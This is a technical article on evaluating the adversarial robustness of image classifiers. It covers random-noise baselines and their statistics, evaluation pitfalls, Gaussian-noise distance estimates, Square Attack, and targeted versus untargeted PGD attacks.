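If every draw leaves the label correct, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which n draws would have a 5% chance of finding no error, which is close to 3/n. Finding no error in 10,000 draws therefore limits p to about 0.03%, and finding none in 300,000 limits it to about 0.001%. Neither result shows that p is zero. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

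The limit also depends on the distribution from which the evaluator drew the noise. A result for uniform noise does not apply to random signs, because the classifier can misclassify a different share of draws from each distribution, even on the same image. The evaluator should therefore report both the distribution and the number of draws.

Zimmermann and colleagues instead recommend about as many random draws as the attack under test makes queries to the model, such as 100 draws for 100 steps of PGD. This compares the two methods at similar effort, but 100 draws without an error rule out only an error share above about 3%. Reporting this comparison alongside the longer search is better than replacing the search with it.

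### The cost

Each draw takes one forward pass (one run of the classifier). Running 10,000 draws on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 100 million forward passes, while 300,000 draws on each of a hundred images takes 30 million. A PGD attack with 100 steps needs a forward and a backward pass at each step, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes. Attacking every test image once with PGD therefore takes the equivalent of around 3 million forward passes, much less than the random-noise baseline that is meant to check it.

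The attack is still practical for small images. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' smoothing experiments, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about four hours, and the hundred-image version would take 75 minutes. On ImageNet, 10,000 draws on each of the usual 50,000 images would take more than 150 hours, and the hundred-image version would take about nine.

Stopping at the first error on each image saves time when noise breaks the image easily. If computing time is short, the evaluator should first test the images that the white-box attack failed to break, since an error on any of them lowers the accuracy under attack. Estimating how often noise succeeds overall still requires a random sample of the correctly classified images.

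### Searching from far away

Carlini and colleagues also recommend a search that starts with noise at a large distance from the original image, where errors are common, rather than at the stated budget. After each error, the evaluator samples only at smaller distances. The result for each image is the smallest random change that caused an error, and the evaluator can compare its size with any budget in the same norm.

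The recommendation does not specify how to choose the next distance. Drawing uniformly from all points closer than the last error would be very slow, because nearly all of them are almost as far away as that error. On a CIFAR-10 image, each new error would shorten the distance by only about 0.03% on average, so halving it would take around 2,100 errors. It is more practical to reduce the distance by a fixed proportion, say 5%, after each error and then draw new directions at the new distance.

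Alternatively, the evaluator can move along a line from the original image towards random noise. Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, includes a version that blends the image with uniform noise in small steps until the label changes. By default it tries 1,000 directions with up to 1,000 steps each.

Starting far away also tests the code, because if even enormous noise never causes an error, the program is probably not passing the altered images to the classifier. But many of the draws then fall outside the budget, and only those made at the stated budget count towards n in the 3/n limit. A search that used 300,000 draws in total may therefore support a much weaker limit than 3/300,000.

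### The worst of many draws and the average

Papers often report accuracy in noise, which is the share of noisy images that the classifier labels correctly. This averages over random changes, while a random-noise attack counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every random change tried. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, call this stricter test "worst-of-k", where k is the number of random changes tried per image.

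Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate under random noise. If each image is misclassified on 1% of noise draws, about 37% of images survive 100 draws without an error, and practically none survive 10,000. But if 1% of images are misclassified on every draw and the rest never are, 99% survive any number of draws. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of images that survive many draws.

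*PixelDefend* (2017) reports an average of this kind for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 92.0% on unaltered images and 87.3% on randomly altered ones at a budget of 8/255. An evaluator can't tell from these figures whether 10,000 draws per image would leave accuracy near 87% or reduce it to almost zero.

Engstrom and colleagues studied small rotations and shifts, which can be tested on a fine grid. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept reasonable accuracy under a single random movement, but the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift lowered it from 93% to 3%. Pixel noise can't be tested on such a grid, so the gap between the average and the true worst case is much harder to measure.

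The 2019 checklist includes both kinds of test, which probably adds to the confusion. For defences claimed to be generally robust, Carlini and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise with increasing σ. This is a reasonable test of how well a classifier handles poor-quality images, but it does not replace the 10,000-draw attack.

### Errors in running the baseline

Default settings in common software cause several of the usual mistakes. The "Gaussian noise" attack in Torchattacks, another attack library, draws noise once per image with σ = 0.1 and has no budget setting. PyTorch's *GaussianNoise*, a general tool for altering images, has the same default σ. Foolbox scales its noise to a stated size and offers versions that correct for clipping, but its basic noise attacks also draw once. Its repeated versions draw 100 times by default.

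Images that the classifier already gets wrong can inflate the attack's success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and noise makes it mislabel nine of those. The success rate is 1% of the 900, but counting the 100 original errors as successes would raise it to 10.9% of the 1,000. By default, Foolbox's repeated attacks treat an image as a success if it is misclassified before any noise is added. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only attacks on correctly classified images.

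This may also affect the one-pixel baseline of Su and colleagues. Their main test set included misclassified images, and they do not make clear how they counted these. The VGG16 network mislabelled 14.55% of the unaltered images, close to the random search's 15.57% success rate. If the original errors were counted as successes, the random changes had almost no effect on that network.

The opposite mistake is to compare the new label with the classifier's original prediction instead of with the true label. Zimmermann and colleagues found this error in a published evaluation, where the attack turned some wrong predictions into right ones. Switching to the true labels drastically lowered the measured accuracy.

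They also found an evaluation that had not frozen the network's batch-normalisation statistics, the averages it uses to rescale its internal values, so the network behaved differently during the attack. A noise attack could be especially vulnerable to this error, because evaluators often process thousands of noisy copies of one image together, and the averages over such a batch would be very unusual.

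Randomised defences need an additional control because they can mislabel an image without any added noise. If a defence mislabels an unaltered image once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will almost certainly produce at least one error, which a careless evaluator would attribute to added noise. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a randomised network for which only about 20% of the errors first found with uniform noise remained errors at the next step of the attack.

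The remedy is to save each altered image that causes an error and run it many more times with fresh randomness in the defence. The evaluator should run the unaltered image the same number of times and compare the two error rates. The evaluator must also fix the success criterion beforehand, and it should match what is claimed for the defence. For example, if the claim is that the defence is right on most runs, an altered image should count as a success only if it is misclassified on more than half of them.

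### Comparing the results image by image

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks on each image, because overall success rates can hide failures. Suppose PGD breaks 400 of 1,000 correctly classified images and noise breaks 30. PGD looks far stronger, but 12 of those 30 may be among the 600 images that PGD failed to break. The evaluator should list these 12 separately and take the following steps:

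1. Load each saved image and check its true label, its pixel range and its distance from the original. Run it again on the complete defence, and repeat the run if the defence is randomised.
2. Count every confirmed case as an error. In the example, accuracy under attack on these images falls from 60% to 58.8%.
3. Compare the attack's loss at the noisy image with its loss at the point where PGD stopped. A higher loss at the noisy image means that PGD failed to find a better point that was available. A lower loss there means that the loss itself is a poor guide to errors, and the evaluator should try another, such as the negative of the margin.
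4. Start PGD from points near the noisy image, and separately from many new random points. If it succeeds only near the noisy image, the attack probably needs more starting points, a different step size or a better way of estimating gradients.
5. Look for common features among the affected images, such as a shared class or unusually large logits.
6. Run the improved attack on all the images. The flaw that made PGD miss these 12 may also have made it miss others that random noise could not find.

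## What a random-noise result can show

Random noise is a very weak attack on images, so if it fools a classifier, that is strong evidence that the classifier is not robust, but we learn little if it fails. Noise is weak for a geometric reason that a linear classifier is enough to show.

### Why noise is weak in high dimensions

Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, all with the same weight w, and compares the total with a threshold. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst change moves every value by ε in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 3,072wε. If the signs are random instead, about half of the changes help the attacker and the rest offset them. The shift is then a sum of 3,072 independent terms of size wε, so its standard deviation is √3,072 · wε, or about 55wε. Noise therefore typically shifts the score about 1/55 as much as the worst change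 does, and half of the time the shift is against the attacker.

Extra random draws help very little. The best of 10,000 draws typically achieves about 7% of the worst change, and the best of 300,000 achieves about 8%. A draw would need three quarters of its signs right to achieve half of the worst change, and that happens less than once in 10¹⁷⁴ draws.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, random noise achieves the smallest fraction of the worst-case change when the classifier weights all pixel values equally. If the classifier instead gave equal weight to only 100 pixel values and ignored the rest, noise would typically achieve a tenth of the worst-case change.

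Under an ℓ2 budget, only the distance to the boundary matters, not the weights. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a flat boundary is 0.25 away. A random change of length 0.5 typically moves the image about 0.009 towards or away from the boundary. To cross it, the change has to point within 60 degrees of the shortest route, and fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ random directions does. A gradient attack finds the shortest route in a single step, because the gradient of a linear classifier points along it.

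*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, random changes must be longer than the smallest change that alters the label, by a factor proportional to √d, before a small fixed share of them alters it. For a share of 1%, the paper's bounds put this factor between 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

For a linear classifier that tells handwritten fours from fives, the smallest change that altered the label had an average length of 0.08. Random changes had to be 12 times as long, at 0.97, to alter the label 1% of the time. Exact calculation for a flat boundary and 784 pixels also gives a factor of 12. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had factors of 11 and 10, so the result does not seem to depend on the boundary being perfectly flat.

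Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the proof to boundaries that curve only slightly. They also showed that an attacker who picks m random directions and finds the best combination needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one. On four ordinary networks, two of them for ImageNet, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this prediction, even when m was only 1% of d. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is about 31 directions, which reduces the required change from about 55 times the minimum with one random direction to about 10 times.

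### Reading a failure and a success

If 10,000 random changes cause no error, the 3/n limit on the error rate is 0.03%, which means that a flat boundary is probably more than about 6% of the noise's length away. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, that distance is about 0.03, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the rest of the budget. With 300,000 random changes, the distance rises only to about 0.04. An undefended network with an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1 would easily pass either test, so it would be misleading to present such a result as evidence of robustness.

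Suppose that one random change in 10,000 causes an error on an image that PGD failed to break. If the boundary were flat, its distance from the image would be about 7% of the budget, so PGD would have had roughly 15 times the budget it needed. This is hard to explain except by a fault in the attack, such as masked gradients, an unsuitable loss or a programming error.

The boundary may not be flat, and the error could lie in a small isolated region that gradients rarely lead to. Even then, the gradient attack has missed an adversarial example, and probably others that the noise did not hit. This is why the checklist includes a comparison between random and white-box attacks.

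### Estimating a distance from an error rate

An evaluator can also add noise much larger than the perturbation budget, count the errors, and work out from them how close the decision boundary must be. The misclassified noisy images are too far from the originals to qualify as adversarial examples.

Suppose a linear boundary lies at ℓ2 distance D from the image, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

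1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction, Gaussian noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels.
2. The label changes when this part exceeds D, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), with Φ as before.
3. Solving for the distance gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy image. (Randomised smoothing uses the same expression, but there it guarantees a radius for the vote.)

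The measurement takes little compute because it doesn't require observing rare events. If 10 of 1,000 noisy copies are errors, the true error rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8% with 95% confidence. At σ = 0.1, this corresponds to a distance between 0.21 and 0.26. The evaluator should adjust σ for each image until the error rate is around 1%, because an image with no errors gives only a lower limit on the distance.

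Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works for neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

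The estimate can be far off for a single image. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, which is reasonably close. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. Comparing predicted and measured distances over many images is safer. If the gradient attack's distances are several times the predictions on most of them, the attack may be missing closer errors.

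Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the boundary. It bounds distances from the noisy copies instead of from the original image. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary gives exactly this distance. In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies must have an error within 0.23.

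This limit provides a rigorous check on a gradient attack. The evaluator runs the attack from many noisy copies and records how far it has to move each one to reach an error. If the median distance is well above the limit, the attack is certainly missing closer errors. The inequality covers all possible inputs, so the evaluator should not clip the noise or the attack to the valid pixel range. Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and for all five networks the distances were already close to the limit, so PGD had little room for improvement.

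### How defences perform in Gaussian noise

If distance and error rate are linked, a defence that really moves the boundary away should also make fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences already known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, denoising, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues argue that this simple test would have revealed the problem before publication.

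A sound defence plausibly does better in random noise too, but Ford and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet. The defences they chose had already failed, and no robust ImageNet network was publicly available for comparison. The supporting evidence comes from CIFAR-10. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network was 82.8% accurate under shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary network.

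Noise accuracy is also a poor way to rank defences. A network trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 reached 91.8% on the same images, well ahead of adversarial training, although adversarial training gave better protection against attacks. Developers should be concerned if a defence doesn't improve accuracy on noisy images, but an improvement may only mean that they trained it on noise.

One well-known network breaks the pattern in the other direction. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier does worse in noise than an ordinary one:

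| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise | 81.4% | 27.5% |

Yet the network seems to be truly robust within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein (2020) could not lower its accuracy below 88.5% in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. According to Ford and colleagues, the network appears to have learned to threshold the pixels, which removes small changes from nearly black-and-white digits. An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 raises about 16% of black pixels above 0.3. A threshold also makes the boundary far from flat, so the formula no longer applies.

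An evaluator who rejected this network because of its poor noise results would have been wrong about the ℓ∞ claim. The results were still a useful warning, because the network is very weak against ℓ2 attacks, and PGD mostly fails to find them.

### Cases where random search did better

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, one of which is that random sampling finds adversarial examples. In the main text of their 2018 study, however, they diagnosed masked gradients from other signs. One defence they examined, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different network lowered it to 67%. A better gradient attack then lowered it to 30%.

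The other four signs are one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, attacks with unlimited budgets that fail to reach 100% success, and larger budgets that don't increase success. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that gradients are sound. The list does not cover every kind of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had warned it might not. The geometry above shows why the absence of the random-sampling sign is weak reassurance.

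Plain random search does much better when the attacker controls only a few numbers, such as the rotation angle and two shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Besides the grid search, they tried both ten random choices of these three numbers and 200 steps of gradient ascent on them, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image.

| Network | Unaltered | Gradient attack | Ten random tries | Grid search |
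|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on rotated and shifted images | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

Nobody had built these networks to mask gradients, but when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck and, on MNIST, large flat areas. Random tries do not get stuck, and errors are common enough for them to hit. If a fifth of all movements of an image fool the classifier, ten random tries will find at least one 89% of the time. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds the most errors. A finer grid of 7,500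 movements lowered accuracy only slightly further.

For these threat models, evaluators should treat random search as a serious attack and use grid search wherever possible. Even ten random tries overestimated the third network's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

For images with thousands of pixel values, the published successful attacks use the network's responses to guide their search. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, built such an attack for networks with ReLU units. It does not use gradient descent, so there is no step size to set incorrectly. It lowered accuracy about as much as PGD and other leading attacks did, and sometimes much more.

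### How Square Attack works

The most widely used guided search is described by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. Like plain noise, it needs no gradients, but it does need the classifier's scores. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Early squares are large, perhaps 5% of the image (7 by 7 pixels on CIFAR-10), and later ones are smaller.
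3. Inside the square, set the change to +ε or −ε, with one random sign for each colour. Clip the result to the valid pixel range.
4. Run the classifier. If the margin has fallen, keep the new square, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the planned number of runs is used up.

Step 4 makes the difference. In the linear example with equal weights, finding the worst combination of 3,072 signs by random sampling would take around 10⁹²⁵ draws. An attacker who tries reversing one sign at a time, and keeps each reversal that lowers the margin, finds that combination in 3,072 runs.

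The squares make the search faster still. Many image classifiers begin with filters that look at small patches of neighbouring pixels, and a solid square fills more of these patches than scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack needed an average of 401 runs per image when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed solid squares. Both versions broke every image, so the guided search was sufficient on this undefended network even without squares.

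They also attacked the MNIST classifier discussed above, this time with ℓ2 budgets. The table gives its accuracy under each attack.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, an evaluator relying on a single PGD run would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 67 percentage points. This does not contradict the claim made by Mądry and colleagues, because they trained the network for an ℓ∞ budget.

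Results are similar for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that restrict the logits during training. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the logit-squeezing network was 70.6% accurate after one run of PGD and 2.6% accurate after Square Attack. PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0% but took far more computation. On the CIFAR-10 version, however, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 1.7% and Square Attack only to 7.2%, so a guided search like Square Attack cannot replace a well-run gradient attack.

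### What a guided search reveals about the gradient attack

Croce and Hein ran Square Attack and several gradient attacks on the same published defences. On 7 of 28 CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets, Square Attack did better than an improved form of PGD that used the standard cross-entropy loss. They also ran this form of PGD with a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the loss. The table shows three of the seven networks, from Pang et al., Atzmon et al. and Xiao et al.

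| Defence | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | PGD, other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.49% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 44.50% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 31.27% |

PGD failed in the second row because the network's logits are so large that it assigns the true class a probability of almost exactly 1. The computer then rounds most of the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Dividing all the logits by the same number leaves every label unchanged but makes PGD work again. Square Attack was unaffected because it compares margins directly.

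On six of the seven networks, including the first two in the table, PGD with the other loss beat Square Attack. Square Attack had correctly shown that the first gradient attack was faulty, but it had not come close to finding all the errors. The exception is the network of Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack beat every gradient attack that Croce and Hein tried.

In a sound evaluation, gradient-free attacks should succeed less often than gradient-based ones, according to the 2019 checklist. Results for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fit this pattern. Its accuracy was 44.75% under PGD with cross-entropy, which uses gradients, and 53.10% under Square Attack, which does not.

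A small lead over PGD is less alarming from Square Attack than from plain noise, because Square Attack is a strong attack. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.56% and PGD lowered it to 90.57%. PGD stopping in poor local optima can easily cause a gap of two percentage points. An evaluator who sees a lead of 30 or 50 points needs to explain it before reporting any accuracy.

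### When to use a guided search

For a pixel budget on ordinary-sized images, the evaluator should run a guided search whenever the classifier's scores are available. AutoAttack includes one such search, Square Attack, and gives it 5,000 queries per image. That is half the checklist's 10,000 noise draws, so compute is no reason to stop at plain noise.

Plain noise can estimate how common errors are, which a guided search cannot do because its samples depend on one another. It also suits threat models with only a few parameters, such as rotations, and works when the classifier outputs only a label.

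A guided search needs scores that respond to small changes. If a defence rounds its scores or outputs only the label, most squares leave the margin unchanged, so the search gets no guidance from them. Carlini and colleagues warn that thresholding the outputs defeats many gradient-free attacks in this way. With white-box access, the evaluator can usually read the logits before the rounding step. Otherwise, the checklist's advice is to add a hard-label attack, which uses only the labels.

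Randomised defences cause a different problem, because the margin changes between runs on the same image. The search may keep a useless square after a lucky run or reject a good one. Croce and Hein therefore averaged each comparison over 20 runs, and they cut the number of steps to 1,000 to save time. Square Attack still left one randomised CIFAR-10 defence at 78.61% accuracy, while PGD with averaged gradients lowered it to 48.81%. When a guided search fails on a randomised defence, the evaluator should first suspect noise in the comparisons.

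## Running untargeted and targeted attacks

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), untargeted and targeted attacks differ only in which labels count as success. A targeted attack must produce the chosen class, while an untargeted attack can produce any class except the true one.

A perfect untargeted attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so it succeeds on every image for which a targeted attack on any class succeeds. A perfect attack aimed at a single class can miss adversarial examples in other classes. For example, a photograph of a cat may have adversarial examples classified as "dog" but none classified as "ship", so a perfect attack aimed at "ship" would fail even though the image is not robust. On CIFAR-10, a targeted attacker has to aim at all nine wrong classes to match the perfect untargeted attack.

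Targeting several classes in turn often finds adversarial examples for images on which an untargeted attack fails. Targeted attacks are therefore useful for testing a claim of untargeted robustness, even though in theory they are unnecessary. Real attacks follow the gradient of a loss, and an untargeted loss can lead them away from the only adversarial examples available.

### Three losses

Attackers can't follow the gradient of the error itself, because the label stays constant and then changes in a jump. They climb a smoother substitute instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that attacks of this kind are known to overestimate robustness. With zᵢ for the logit of class i, y for the true class and t for a target class, three common choices are:

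- cross-entropy: −z_y + log Σ exp(zᵢ), summed over all classes
- margin loss: −z_y + the highest logit of any wrong class
- logit difference: −z_y + z_t

The margin loss is the negative of the margin. A positive logit difference means the image is misclassified, though the predicted class may be a third one with an even higher logit.

The losses differ in which wrong classes they push the input towards. The gradient of the cross-entropy is the sum of pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y) over all wrong classes, where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives class i. It therefore pushes towards every wrong class at once, with more weight on the likelier ones. The margin loss pushes only towards the wrong class with the highest logit at the current step, while the logit difference pushes towards the same class at every step.

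### An example with one pixel

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1. The true class is 0, and there are two wrong classes:

- z1 − z0 = −0.5 + 0.4δ
- z2 − z0 = −0.6 − 0.8δ

Both differences are negative at δ = 0, so the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly. It can never choose class 1, because that class's difference is still −0.1 at δ = 1. It chooses class 2 for any δ below −0.75, and the difference for class 2 reaches 0.2 at δ = −1.

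With the margin loss, an untargeted attack that starts at δ = 0 moves towards class 1, which is slightly ahead of class 2 there. The loss rises with δ, so the attack stops at δ = 1, where the loss is −0.1 and the classifier still gives the correct label. More steps would not help, because any small move back lowers the loss. An attack targeting class 2 moves the other way and succeeds at δ = −1.

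A random start helps only about 46% of the time, because the margin loss leads to class 2 only from starting points below δ ≈ −0.083, where the two differences are equal. With two random starts, the attack succeeds about 71% of the time, and with five, about 95%. Aiming at each class once takes two runs and always succeeds.

Cross-entropy happens to do better here. Class 2 has the steeper slope, which outweighs class 1's small lead, so the attack succeeds from δ = 0 and from about 75% of random starts. But this result depends on the scale of the logits. If the defender multiplies all of them by ten, the labels stay the same but the success rate from random starts falls to about 49%, because cross-entropy then behaves almost like the margin loss.

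### The multi-targeted attack

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned the idea of trying every class into a general attack. For each correctly classified image, it works as follows:

1. List the wrong classes to aim at. On CIFAR-10 this can be all nine.
2. Take the first target t and choose a random starting point within the budget.
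3. Run PGD on the logit difference z_t − z_y.
4. Check the label after each step. If it is wrong, save the image and stop, even if the label is not t.
5. If the run fails, try the planned number of new starting points, then go on to the next target.

Any wrong label counts as a success, so this is an untargeted attack that uses targeted losses. Its results are directly comparable with those of ordinary untargeted PGD.

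The attack is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change, given one run per wrong class and enough steps, if the classifier is locally linear and the allowed region is convex. Locally linear means that every logit is a linear function of the pixel values throughout the region, and the region is convex for any ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. Each logit difference is then linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere in the region and PGD reaches its maximum from any start. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so the best run also maximises the margin loss. Maximising the margin loss directly can end at a lower local maximum, as in the one-pixel example.

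Gowal and colleagues tested ordinary PGD on a million random linear classifiers, each with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, it found one 96.16% of the time using two random starts. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A robust classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is likely to be least reliable on good defences.

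They then compared the attacks on published networks, with the same number of gradient steps for each. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary PGD | Multi-targeted | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |

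On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD used 180 random starts per image, and the multi-targeted attack used 20 for each of nine targets, with 1,000 steps per start. The last column counts an image as an error if any attack succeeded on it, including an attack that switches between the margin loss and the logit differences from one start to the next.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, at 46 and 63 images out of 10,000, but the comparison gave ordinary PGD an advantage. Gowal and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each network and kept those of the multi-targeted attack fixed. They also found that extra restarts had almost stopped helping ordinary PGD. On the CIFAR-10 networks, one start per target did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts.

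### Why ordinary PGD did better on MNIST

The multi-targeted attack divides its restarts among the targets, so on MNIST each target gets only a ninth of them. This does little to weaken the attack if one or two starts are enough to find the peak of each logit difference, which is likely when the classifier is nearly linear. If the logit differences have many local peaks, the number of starts matters more than the choice of loss.

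Gowal and colleagues measured linearity by computing the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of several test images. In a linear classifier, each logit has the same gradient at every point. The CIFAR-10 networks came close to this, but the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did not, probably because it thresholds pixels.

Results on two further MNIST networks support the explanation. On a network about as large as that of Mądry and colleagues, the multi-targeted attack did worse than ordinary PGD with equal compute, leaving accuracy at 92.96% compared with 91.98% for PGD. With nine times the compute, it lowered accuracy to 92.05%, nearly matching PGD. On a much smaller and more linear network, the multi-targeted attack did better than PGD with equal compute (73.56% against 74.13%).

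Croce and Hein found the same split between datasets when they compared untargeted and targeted versions of one attack. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy for 35 of 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On MNIST, the untargeted version was the stronger attack for six of nine networks. The targeted version made nine runs per image and the untargeted one five. The extra runs may explain some of the smaller differences, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, given how little Gowal and colleagues gained from extra restarts.

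An evaluator rarely knows beforehand how linear a new defence is, so it is best to run both untargeted and targeted attacks and count an image as an error if either succeeds. On the MNIST network in the table, combining the attacks caused errors on 25 more images than the multi-targeted attack alone, and three more than ordinary PGD alone.

### How many target classes

An evaluator can target all nine wrong classes in a ten-class dataset, but with 1,000 classes, running 100 steps for each wrong class would take 99,900 steps per image. Most attacks therefore target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image.

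Targeted attacks often need to try only a few of the wrong classes. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues tested, targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat ordinary PGD with the same compute. It also beat ordinary PGD on all three of their ImageNet networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Croce and Hein use nine targets on every dataset, including ImageNet, where nine is less than 1% of the wrong classes.

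The ranking on the unaltered image can be misleading, though. In the one-pixel example, class 1 ranks first, so an attacker with a single target would choose the one class that can't become the prediction. An evaluator can test for this on a few hundred images by raising the number of targets from, say, two to five, nine and 20, until the accuracy stops falling. Adding the classes that rank highest where the untargeted attack stopped can also help.

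Choosing one target at random for each image is a much weaker test, and it has led to disputes over ImageNet results.

### Restarts, steps and step size

Poor attack settings can affect measured accuracy more than the choice between targeted and untargeted losses. The public leaderboard for TRADES listed an accuracy of 56.53% under 1,000 steps of standard PGD. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 54.05% by tuning the settings and dividing the same number of steps into 20 runs of 50. Using 180 times as many steps lowered it only to 53.70%, and switching to the multi-targeted attack lowered it to 53.07%.

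They recommend tuning the loss and step size with a single start, then spending the remaining compute on restarts. They usually begin tuning with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value. The initial schedule sets the step size to 0.1, then cuts it tenfold halfway through the run and tenfold again after three quarters. The common choice of fixed steps of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every network they tested.

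Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss.

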